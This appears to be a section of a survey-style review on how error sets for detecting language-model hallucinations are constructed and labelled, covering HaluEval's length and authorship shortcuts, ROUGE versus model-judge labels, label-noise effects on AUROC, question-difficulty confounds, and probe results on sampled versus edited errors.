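Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write false answers, dialogue replies and summaries, 10,000 of each. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies a passage of background knowledge and a right answer for each one. The procedure for questions was as follows:

1. ChatGPT received the passage, the question and the right answer, and an instruction to write something plausible but false. The instruction described four ways to go wrong: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. In one worked example, "U.S. Highway 60" became "U.S. Highway 70".
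2. ChatGPT wrote one false answer after reading the whole instruction at once, and another after going through it piece by piece in a conversation.
3. ChatGPT then compared the two and chose the better one. The worked examples for this step showed a right answer beating a false one, so that ChatGPT would choose whichever false answer looked more like a right one.

For example, HaluEval has a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party".

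The instruction determined which kinds of error could occur, and the last step kept the most convincing error instead of the most common one. That step also didn't check that the chosen answer was false. If one of the two candidates was correct, ChatGPT would probably have chosen it.

HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to general requests, and human judges found errors in 977 of them (19.5%). These errors are the model's own mistakes, so a score "on HaluEval" could refer to either these or the hallucinations written on request. The 19.5% probably overstates how often ChatGPT erred on such requests, because Li and colleagues kept the requests for which three sampled replies differed most.

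### Measuring length instead of truth

The instruction allowed ChatGPT's false answers to be about five words longer than the right ones. Friel and Sanyal (2023) found that the false answers averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. That gap is probably closer to nine words than five, so ChatGPT seems to have exceeded the limit often. They also found that 90% of the right answers were under 25 characters, compared to 5% of the false ones. Their paper, *ChainPoll*, presents a detector sold by their company, Galileo.

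A hypothetical detector uses only length and flags every answer of 25 characters or more. If it flags 950 of 1,000 false answers and 100 of 1,000 right ones, its recall is 95% and its specificity, the share of right answers it does not flag, is 90%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 92.5%, and its precision is about 90%.

Length works even better when a detector can compare the two answers to a question. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that the shorter answer in HaluEval was right 95.9% of the time. The paper therefore dropped HaluEval from its tests, along with its own paired version of TriviaQA, where the shorter answer was right 88.8% of the time.

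Language models did much worse than this when Li and colleagues asked them whether individual answers were hallucinated. ChatGPT was right 62.59% of the time and the best model, Claude 2, 69.78%, so HaluEval looked like a hard benchmark. Li and colleagues hadn't trained these models on HaluEval, so the models had little opportunity to learn that long answers were usually false. The length cue is a bigger problem for detectors that are trained on HaluEval or happen to be sensitive to length.

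Removing every difference in length might not be right either. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers Mistral produced by itself also tended to be longer when a model judge marked them wrong. The difference in HaluEval is a problem because it is so large and comes at least partly from an instruction. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a similar gap in a newer set of 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, where the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the others averaged 35.0.

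### Detecting the author instead of the error

HaluEval would have another problem even if all its answers were the same length. People wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a detector can learn to recognize who wrote an answer. (Friel and Sanyal describe the right answers as ordinary ChatGPT output, but they come from HotpotQA.)

A detector that recognized machine-written text perfectly but could not tell true answers from false ones would have an AUROC of 1 on a set like this one. In use, however, a model writes all the answers, so the detector would give right and wrong ones the same high score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

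A simple classifier that uses only which words appear in an answer, not their order, can pick up such cues. In the 2026 paper that tested the shortest-answer rule, one reached an AUROC of 0.966 on HaluEval. Some of this must come from length, because longer answers contain more words, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.98 for a method that only compares texts, but they describe HaluEval as putting the right and false answers in the same prompt. Li and colleagues showed models one answer at a time, so the 0.98 doesn't necessarily apply to their setup.

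Editing a text reduces the authorship cue because most of the words stay the same, but the edited words may still have a different author from the rest. A better solution is to have one model write both the right and the wrong answers. Deng and colleagues do this with HaluEval's questions. They hide the benchmark's hallucinated answers from the models and use those answers only to help judge what the models write.

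### Are real errors too scarce to use?

The usual defense of constructed errors is that real ones are scarce early in development. This defense works only if careful edits can imitate the errors that appear later. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* used 468 texts from Expedia's travel products, such as summaries of customer-support chats. Too few of these contained hallucinations, so GPT-4o edited the correct ones by changing or adding a fact.

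Some of the additions are more believable as model errors than others. When a description said that a property was within walking distance of a beach, GPT-4o added that a farmers' market was held there every Saturday morning, which a model might plausibly invent. It also added to a summary of a booking that the price was "roughly equivalent to the cost of a new iPhone 14", which a summarization model would be much less likely to write. Since the data contained no real errors, the paper couldn't test whether a detector that catches these edits would also catch real mistakes.

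Friel and Sanyal estimated how much rarer errors became as models improved. They had GPT-4 check summaries that older models and ChatGPT had written of the same articles. It found hallucinations in 20% of the older models' summaries and 3% of ChatGPT's. At 3%, someone who wanted 100 errors would need to check about 3,300 summaries.

The older models' errors are real, but using them doesn't solve this problem. Some of those models wrote barely coherent text, and a detector could find their errors by looking for text to which a modern model assigns low probability. GPTScore, which works this way, performed well on the old summaries but had an average AUROC of only 0.524 on newer tests that Friel and Sanyal assembled, mostly from ChatGPT's answers to harder tasks.

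Goyal and Durrett's results allow a more direct test of the defense. On XSum, their best detector trained on 2,000 summaries that people had judged reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7%, while the best one trained on 40,000 or more constructed examples reached 54.2%.

But the detectors trained on real XSum errors did poorly on CNN/Daily Mail, with the best scoring 55.9%. The best detector trained on rule-based edits of CNN/Daily Mail summaries scored 76.7%. Constructed errors from the target dataset were more useful here than real errors from a different one. This is the best evidence for the scarcity defense, and it applies to developers who have no judged outputs from their own task. Developers who can get a couple of thousand judged outputs should use those instead of constructed errors.

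The outputs don't always have to come from the model the developer wants to check. Within XSum, detectors trained only on other models' summaries did about as well on a given model's summaries as detectors also trained on some of that model's own. These detectors read only text, so the result doesn't extend to probes.

### Can better construction close the gap?

Some researchers think constructed errors will always differ from real ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts that machine translation researchers in 2021 had too few labeled errors, so they corrupted good sentences and had BART rewrite them fluently. In 2023, others argued that the results were fundamentally unlike translation systems' own hallucinations, some of which are repetitive or unrelated to the source. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) makes a similar argument about falsehoods written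 on request, and offers instead a benchmark of errors that people found in real conversations. These arguments give good reason to expect a difference, but measuring its size requires a comparison.

One way to make constructed errors more realistic is to change as little as possible. Each wrong option in FACTOR, a set of news, encyclopedia and expert texts, differs from the right one by a single fact. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that choosing the shortest of four options gives the right one at most 5.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper treats this as a sign that length doesn't reveal the right option. That could be true if the options often tie for shortest, but the right option might also tend to be longer, in which case length would help identify it. Testing how often the longest option is right would settle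 this.

Small edits that change one fact in a fluent passage also tend to make the passage less probable, so a detector can succeed by flagging improbable text, as it can with distractors that the model would never write. Choosing the option to which Llama 3.1 8B assigned the highest probability per token gave the right answer 57.9–74.6% of the time, depending on the type of text, and did better than detectors trained on the model's activations.

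Real outputs can also contain several errors that affect each other, as *OptArgus* points out about mathematical models, but an editor usually inserts one at a time. A list of error types also leaves out some real mistakes. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which prompted strong models for wrong code completions, notes that its four types don't cover off-by-one errors, among other real mistakes.

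A few recent projects have compared constructed and real errors directly. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, compared the two on title length, number of authors and year of publication, and found no significant difference for six of nine types of error. It rightly warns that this doesn't show the two are equivalent. It had only about 5 to 20 real errors of each type, too few to reveal any but large differences, and constructed citations can be unrealistic in ways these three features don't capture.

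*HalluGen* (2025) shows that realistic-looking synthetic errors can still be easier to detect than real ones. It studies models that restore degraded images and sometimes add false details. A detector trained on its synthetic errors had an AUROC of 0.91 on new synthetic errors that contradicted the degraded image, 0.77 on new ones that didn't, and 0.73 on the output of real restoration models. The last score is far better than chance, but testing only on the first kind of synthetic error would have greatly overstated how well the detector works on real output.

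The most encouraging result is from *HalluPeer* (2026), which studies false statements in scientific peer reviews. It trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews. The detectors did about as well when Mistral or Llama models inserted the errors, so they probably weren't relying on one model's style. But all three models followed the same procedure, which could have given their errors common features. The best detector also caught all 20 real errors that people found in 1,161 reviews from a different conference.

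However, these errors were made by reviewers, not by a language model under study, and there were only 20 of them. A detector that catches 86% of errors in the long run would catch all 20 about 5% of the time. The detector also had a false positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews and each error was in a different review, the detector flagged about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 faulty ones, so only about 7% of the reviews it flagged contained an error.

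## What can go wrong when a model's own answers are judged?

Using a model's own mistakes avoids most of the problems with constructed errors, but a researcher still has to choose the questions, set up the model and judge which answers are wrong. These choices affect which mistakes enter the error set, and some answers will be misjudged.

### Getting the model to answer

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors likely tokens when it writes. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. The imaginary model that answers "Indian" to the Java Trench question 80% of the time would answer "Indian" every time and make no errors. At temperature 1, it would make about 20 errors per 100 answers. A researcher can collect more errors by raising the temperature, but many will be mistakes that the model rarely makes at the setting people use.

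Published studies differ in how they generate the model's answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) took the model's most likely answer, then sampled more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.

The prompt can also change how often a model refuses to answer and how often it is right. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,610 questions of NQ-Open, which come from Google searches. With only an instruction to answer briefly, the model refused 139 questions and got 43.2% right, according to a model acting as judge. With five worked examples in the prompt, it refused 692 and got 29.2% right.

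The paper counted refusals as hallucinations, so about 27% of the "wrong" answers in the second set are refusals, which are easy to spot. If a detector ranks every refusal above every right answer and has an AUROC of 0.70 on the other wrong answers, its overall AUROC is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.78. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as wrong, and their probe gave those responses some of its most extreme scores.

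Researchers often choose questions that will produce enough errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked datasets on which their models had middling accuracy. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied agents that call software tools, and chose scenarios likely to make an agent fill in details the user never gave. They left out other failures, such as badly formatted dates. For one model, 35.0% of the tool calls in their main test contained invented details, compared with 20.7% in a different set of tasks. Their detector's F1 fell from 0.870 to 0.670 between the two tests, while its AUROC fell only from 0.966 to 0.925. They attribute part of the drop in F1 to the lower rate of invented details.

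Dropping unclear cases makes an error set cleaner but also easier to judge. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) collected four human labels for each of 450 answers. They plotted the scores from AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts, and found that the scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. But they plotted only the answers on which all the annotators agreed, which are probably the easiest for any labeling method.

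An error set also comes from one version of a model. The label on "Pacific Ocean" stays correct when a developer releases a new version, but the new version may no longer give that answer. The mix of errors and the base rate change too. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested detectors on RAGTruth's responses. Across the pooled models, 34.9% of responses contained errors, but on responses from two models with error rates near 10%, F1 was only about 0.40.

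Some datasets avoid this problem by labeling questions instead of answers, but they don't measure a model's errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give the example of SelfAware, which labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. The label is the same for every model, regardless of the model's knowledge.

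### Comparing an answer with a reference

Most question datasets supply a reference answer, and researchers label a model's answer by comparing it with the reference. This fails if the reference is incomplete. Seo and colleagues describe a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field for which the only accepted answer is "physics". Bernoulli was also a mathematician, so a model that answered "mathematics" would be right but would be labeled wrong.

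Reference answers can also be wrong. A table of examples from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gives 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who was born around 1879. The error is either in the reference answer itself or only in the table. If it is in the reference answer, a model that gave the right year would have been marked wrong.

The simplest comparison checks whether the answer contains the reference, as Simhi and colleagues did. It accepts long answers, but it would also accept "The Pacific, not the Indian Ocean". Many papers instead use ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that its inventor designed for summaries. Suppose the reference has *m* words, the answer has *n*, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in the same order but possibly with gaps, has *c*. Precision is *c*/*n*, recall is *c*/*m*, and their harmonic mean is

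F1 = 2*c* / (*m* + *n*).

A common rule labels an answer wrong if this is below 0.3. Three examples from *The Illusion of Progress* show how the rule fails:

| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label | Actually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Wrong | Right |
| Relief (shown on a topographic map) | Elevation | 0 | Wrong | Right |
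| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right | Wrong |

The paper found that the first kind of mistake was the most common, and the formula explains why. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of *n* words scores at most 2/(*n* + 1). This is below 0.3 once the answer has six or more words, so the rule labels all such answers wrong, even the correct ones.

The paper also labeled the answers with a model judge, GPT-4o mini. Mistral 7B often ignored the instruction to be brief. With no worked examples in the prompt, 64.8% of its answers to TriviaQA questions were right according to the judge, but only 29.0% were right according to ROUGE. At least half of the answers that ROUGE labeled wrong were therefore right according to the judge. A study of Mistral's errors that used those answers would mostly describe how the model phrases things.

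### How often do judges agree with people?

*The Illusion of Progress* checked both methods on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Three people labeled each answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799. (Kappa is 0 if labelers agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree.)

The published precision, recall and kappa figures all fit the following counts. People considered 70 of the 200 answers wrong. GPT-4o mini flagged 91 answers, including 67 of those 70. ROUGE also flagged 67 of the 70, but it flagged 167 answers in total, so 100 of its flags were on right answers. GPT-4o mini therefore agreed with people on 173 answers (86.5%), and ROUGE on 97 (48.5%).

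These percentages don't apply to Mistral's answers in general, because the paper's sample deliberately overrepresents cases where the two methods disagreed. Both methods probably do better on a random sample. The sample can't have consisted entirely of disagreements, although the appendix implies that it did. If it had, each method would have missed every wrong answer that the other caught, but both caught 67 of 70.

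In a broader comparison, Santilli and colleagues tested seven automatic methods against people's labels for 450 answers that Qwen2.5 7B gave to questions from three datasets. The two model-based judges agreed best with people, followed by a recall-only version of ROUGE-L that requires the answer to contain every word of the reference, in order. Methods based on word overlap or on the similarity of numerical representations of the texts were very sensitive to the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold varied between datasets. Published papers have used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

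The annotators in this study had to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether an answer meant the same as the reference. High agreement between the judge and the annotators therefore shows that both can compare two texts. If a reference were wrong, both would repeat its error.

Judging is harder without a short reference answer. *Grounding Probes* tested MiniCheck, a small model that checks statements against documents, on RAGTruth. Its AUROC against the human labels was only 0.663. For tool calls, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had a language model play the user and keep a hidden list of the details it had revealed. If an agent booked a flight for a particular date before the user had given one, a program labeled the date as an error. These labels matched manual evaluation 89% of the time. They used the program's labels for training but had a person check all the test labels.

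### Replacing the overlap labels

*The Illusion of Progress* then measured how much the labels affected detector scores. It tested six detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three datasets, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from GPT-4o mini. It also tested answer length in tokens as a detector. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts without worked examples. The detectors Eigenscore and eRank measure how spread out a model's internal activations are, Eigenscore across several sampled answers and eRank within one answer.

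| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
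| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat all six detectors for both models. With judge labels, semantic entropy was best, and answer length ranked fourth for Llama and third for Mistral.

The paper's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% from the original score. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the lower score. Neither percentage is very informative, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance fell by about three-quarters.

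No AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5, although several are barely above it. The paper may have reversed the scores of any detector that ranked answers the wrong way round, in which case some of these AUROCs are higher than a user could expect.

The effect was smaller when the prompt contained five worked examples, because the answers then looked more like the references. Llama's average score for perplexity was almost the same with both kinds of label (0.783 and 0.784), but Mistral's still fell from 0.777 to 0.635.

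Answer length still helped predict errors when a judge labeled the answers. With worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Only semantic entropy did better for Mistral. *Grounding Probes* found something similar with human labels on RAGTruth, where response length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering but was close to chance for summaries (0.515) and descriptions of structured data (0.482). One plausible reason length can predict errors is that a longer answer has more places to go wrong.

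Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that length ranked last when a judge labelled the answers. They asked for each answer in a single brief sentence, which may have given a detector less variation in length to use.

The models in these studies are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so their exact scores are mostly of historical interest. But ROUGE is still calculated the same way, so it would penalize a newer model just as heavily for explaining its answers.

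### Random errors in the labels

Even a good judge mislabels some answers. The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate if these mistakes are independent of the detector. This means that right answers the judge marks wrong have the same distribution of detector scores as other right answers, and likewise for wrong answers it marks right.

Let *a* be the share of answers labeled wrong that are really right, and *b* the share of answers labeled right that are really wrong. AUROC compares one answer labeled wrong with one labeled right, and there are four possibilities:

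- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The detector ranks the pair properly with probability *A*, its true AUROC.
- Both labels are incorrect, with probability *ab*. The detector seems to succeed with probability 1 − *A*.
- Both answers are really right, with probability *a*(1 − *b*). The detector succeeds half the time.
- Both answers are really wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*b*. The detector again succeeds half the time.

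Adding these up and simplifying gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved an equivalent result. For example, if *a* is 0.10, *b* is 0.15 and the true AUROC is 0.90, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.80.

Errors of this kind make every detector look worse, but as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, they don't change the ranking, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. A researcher can also estimate *a* and *b* by having people check some of the labels, then reverse the calculation to recover the 0.90.

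*a* and *b* are easily confused with a judge's error rates, but they also depend on what share of the answers are wrong. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the judge labels 525 answers as wrong, 50 of which are right, so *a* is 50/525, or 9.5%. It labels the other 475 as right, 25 of which are wrong, so *b* is 25/475, or 5.3%. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will score 0.84. If only 100 answers are wrong, the same judge labels 185 as wrong, 90 of which are right. Now *a* is 49%, *b* is 0.6%, and the same detector will score 0.70.

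AUROC depends on the base rate of errors when the labels come from an imperfect judge, though not when the labels are perfect. As models improve and their errors become rarer, a judge that was good enough for an older model can make every detector look poor.

### Errors that depend on length

*The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE's labels with those of a much more accurate judge, and all six detectors then scored lower on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The formula doesn't explain this drop, because the scores should have risen if ROUGE's errors had been independent of the detectors.

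Independence fails when the same property of an answer affects both the label and the detector's score, and this can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose half of 100 answers are right and half are wrong, with equal numbers of short and long answers in each half. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. If a labeling rule labels every short answer correctly but marks every long answer as wrong, it marks 75 answers as wrong (25 short and 50 long) and 25 as right, all of them short.

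The length detector now ranks an answer labeled wrong above one labeled right two-thirds of the time and ties them the rest of the time, for an AUROC of 0.83. A second detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and ignores length, so the formula applies to it. With *a* equal to one-third and *b* equal to 0, its observed AUROC is 0.70, which is lower than the length detector's even though the length detector is useless.

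Santilli and colleagues proved that any shared bias of this kind can change the ranking of detectors, and found that it does in practice. They tested eight detectors with seven kinds of label on four models' answers to four datasets, and the ranking changed with the labels. One detector uses the probability of the whole answer without adjusting for length, so it rates long answers as more doubtful. Overlap labels also mark long answers wrong more often.

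Several of the detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* depend on answer length without taking it as an explicit input. For Mistral, Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.894, compared with 0.631 for semantic entropy, and its performance fell more when the labels changed. Duplicating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without changing their claims, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964.

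A model judge removes most of the length problem but can introduce others. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the detector, because the judge and detector may make the same mistakes, and the detector would get credit for them. They also suggest that writing style could affect both a judge and a detector that asks a model to state its confidence. Length is the best-documented shared bias partly because it is the easiest to measure.

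### Wrong answers or hard questions?

Even with perfect labels, a detector can succeed by identifying hard questions, without responding to the answer at all. Most error sets contain one answer per question, and a model gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so most of the wrong answers belong to hard questions.

A detector can get a high AUROC without reading any answers. For example, a question set might be half hard questions, with a 90% chance of a wrong answer, and half easy ones, with a 10% chance. A detector that sees only the question flags the hard ones. AUROC compares pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 81% of these pairs, the wrong answer belongs to a hard question and the right one to an easy question, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 18%, both questions are equally difficult and the detector ties, which counts as half. In the remaining 1%, it ranks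 them backwards. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested real detectors of this kind on six models. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it wrote anything. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.734 and 0.826.

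They compared this with classifiers that used no activations from the model under study. An OpenAI embedding model turned each question into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned from these which questions the studied model got wrong. These classifiers reached 0.759 to 0.852 on TriviaQA and beat the probe for five of the six models. The classifiers could only have learned which kinds of questions each model tends to miss.

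Seo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. In ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, Llama 3 8B answered nearly all the questions correctly in some subject areas and hardly any in others, so a detector could do well there by learning to recognize the subject. Some datasets mix two-option questions with open-ended ones, and a model that guesses will get half of the two-option questions right. Incomplete reference answers also contribute. If "physics" is the only accepted answer for people who worked in several fields, questions of that type will seem hard.

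They propose subtracting the score that a detector could get from the question alone, and treating the rest as evidence that the detector uses information about the model. This check is useful but, as they acknowledge, approximate. If information about the question and information about the model overlap, the subtraction attributes all of the overlap to the question.

Probes also seem to pick up some information about whether a particular model will succeed, beyond the topic of the question. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on questions about which country a city is in, the probe for Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.710 for the classifier based on embeddings. The probe also beat the embedding classifier on most of the other new datasets, though no method worked well on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. But a probe that uses only activations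 from before the model answers can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

More recent work suggests that much of detectors' performance comes from the question rather than the answer, at least when answers are short. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model gets a question wrong, instead of whether one sampled answer was wrong. On tasks with short, constrained answers, these probes performed nearly as well as detectors that also read the answer. On long, multi-step tasks, reading the answer gave a clear advantage.

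*Confidently Wrong* (2026) looked at questions about financial reports that a model answered the same way in all eight attempts. On one benchmark, a probe given only the prompt still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, and adding the answer to the probe's input brought a smaller gain for two of the models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), however, found that for models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output was at least as good a signal as activations from before it answered.

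Whether this is a problem depends on what a study claims. A warning that a question is hard helps someone decide when to double-check a chatbot, but it isn't evidence that the detector has recognized a false statement.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A researcher can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The researcher samples several answers to each question, as *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* does, then judges each answer and keeps only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For each question, the researcher calculates how often the detector scores a wrong answer higher than a right one, counting ties as half, and then averages over questions. A detector that sees only the question gives all of its answers the same score, so it gets exactly 0.5.

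The imaginary model's 100 answers about the Java Trench would give 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. Many of these would be identical, so it makes sense to count each question once, however many pairs it supplies.

Distractors also allow comparisons within a question, but here the model wrote both answers itself.

The method changes which mistakes the set contains, however. If a model gets a question wrong with probability *e*, the chance that *k* samples include both a right and a wrong answer is

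1 − *e*^*k* − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

With eight samples, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is 83% for a question that the model gets wrong 20% of the time, but only 8% for one that it gets wrong 99% of the time. An error set that requires both therefore leaves out most of the errors that a model makes consistently, including the confident ones that *Confidently Wrong* examined. Taking more samples helps only slightly, and raising the temperature adds mistakes that the model wouldn't make in ordinary use.

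Some detectors also behave differently on questions that a model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. A detector that flags minority answers as errors will be correct on the Java Trench question, which the model answers correctly 80% of the time, but wrong on a question where the model repeats the same misconception 80% of the time. Its average score depends on how many questions of each type remain in the set, so researchers should report results for the two types separately.

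## How much does a detector's score depend on the error set?

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 13B, some with constructed errors and others with the model's own errors, then tested each on both kinds. The model is old, but the experiment covers all four combinations of training and test errors on three tasks.

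### The same tasks with sampled and edited errors

Each task gave the model a source to work from. An answer counted as a hallucination if the source didn't support it, even if it was true.

- For news summaries, the model read an article followed by "TL;DR:", and the first three sentences it wrote were the summary.
- For dialogue, it read a conversation and a sentence of background knowledge, then wrote the next reply.
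- For restaurant descriptions, it turned a list of attributes, such as a name and a price range, into a short text.

To collect the model's own errors, CH-Wang and colleagues sampled each token from the model's two most likely options, in proportion to their probabilities. They also chose the number of worked examples in the prompt to give a reasonable balance of faithful and unfaithful answers, so the setup mildly induced the errors.

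Three people then marked the smallest pieces of each answer that would have to change to make it faithful. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two people marked it. The three agreed only moderately on which answers contained errors, with a kappa of 0.39 for news, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurants. Under their strict instructions, the phrase "high prices" counted as a hallucination if the source gave a price range of "more than £30", and a dialogue reply that only expressed an opinion also counted as one.

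The constructed errors came from edits. For news, CH-Wang and colleagues used BUMP, an existing dataset of human-written summaries that people had edited to make them unfaithful. For the other two tasks, they kept a human-written answer and changed the source. In the dialogue task, ChatGPT made the changes, and people repaired its failed attempts. One reply called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and ChatGPT made it wrong by changing the background sentence to call him one of the "least well-known". For restaurants, a program removed or replaced attributes in the source at random, and a person checked that the description no longer matched.

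An advantage of changing the source instead of the answer is that people wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a detector can't separate them by author or style.

The error sets differed in size and in how many answers were wrong:

| Task | Sampled answers | Share wrong | Answers in the edited set | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4,684 | 28% | 1,778 | 50% |
| Dialogue | 924 | 70% | 2,846 | 50% |
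| Restaurants | 4,998 | 54% | 9,950 | 50% |

The probes trained on edited news therefore had less data than those trained on sampled news. For the other two tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues report matching the sizes of the training sets, so they presumably used only part of the edited data.

### Comparing the scores with flagging everything

F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a useless detector can get a high score if most answers are wrong. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *p*, so its F1 is

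2*p* / (1 + *p*).

This score is 0.67 if half the answers are wrong and 0.82 if 70% are. The last column below gives it for each test set. The other scores are for the best probe, which combines the outputs of separate probes on every layer.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Probe's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Sampled | Sampled | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| News | Edited | Sampled | 0.66 | 0.44 |
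| News | Sampled | Edited | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| News | Edited | Edited | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Dialogue | Sampled | Sampled | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Dialogue | Edited | Sampled | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Dialogue | Sampled | Edited | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Dialogue | Edited | Edited | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Restaurants | Sampled | Sampled | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Restaurants | Edited | Sampled | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Restaurants | Sampled | Edited | 0.94 | 0.67 |
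| Restaurants | Edited | Edited | 0.99 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on edits scored 0.86 to 0.99 on other edits, but 0.66 to 0.83 on the model's own errors. On those errors, only the 0.66 for news was clearly better than flagging everything would be. The highest score, 0.83 for dialogue, was about the same as the 0.82 that flagging everything would get.

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edits scored 0.99 on edits and 0.71 on the model's own errors. CH-Wang and colleagues also tested a "coin" that flags answers at random, with the flagging probability chosen to maximize F1, and it also scored 0.71. The coin's precision is *p* however often it flags, while its recall rises the more it flags, so in theory the best coin always flags.

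The edit-trained probes are fairly competitive with other detectors, as the paper says, but those detectors did poorly on two of the tasks. On dialogue, none of them beat flagging everything, and on restaurants the best of them, ChatGPT, scored only 0.74.

The edit-trained probe may have learned something even if it scores no better than the coin. Suppose 54 of 100 restaurant descriptions are wrong, and a detector flags 38 of those and 15 of the 46 right ones. It catches 70% of the errors and falsely flags 33% of the right answers, so it has some ability to tell them apart, but its F1 is still 0.71.

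The F1 of 0.17 for news is also ambiguous. On a test set of 100 edited summaries and 100 faithful ones, a detector that flags nine edited summaries and no faithful ones has an F1 of 0.17, and so does a detector that flags ten of each. The second detector is flagging at random, but the first might rank every edited summary above every faithful one and have its threshold too high, in which case its AUROC would be 1.

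An F1 of 0.17 on a balanced set does mean that the probe caught fewer than one in five errors, whatever its precision. An AUROC would have shown whether a lower threshold could fix this.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the news result may reflect differences between their annotation instructions and BUMP's. Authorship could also have contributed, since the probe was trained on Llama's summaries and people wrote the summaries in BUMP. If the probe gave all human-written text low scores, it would flag few edited summaries even if it ranked them well.

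### Were the edited errors just easier?

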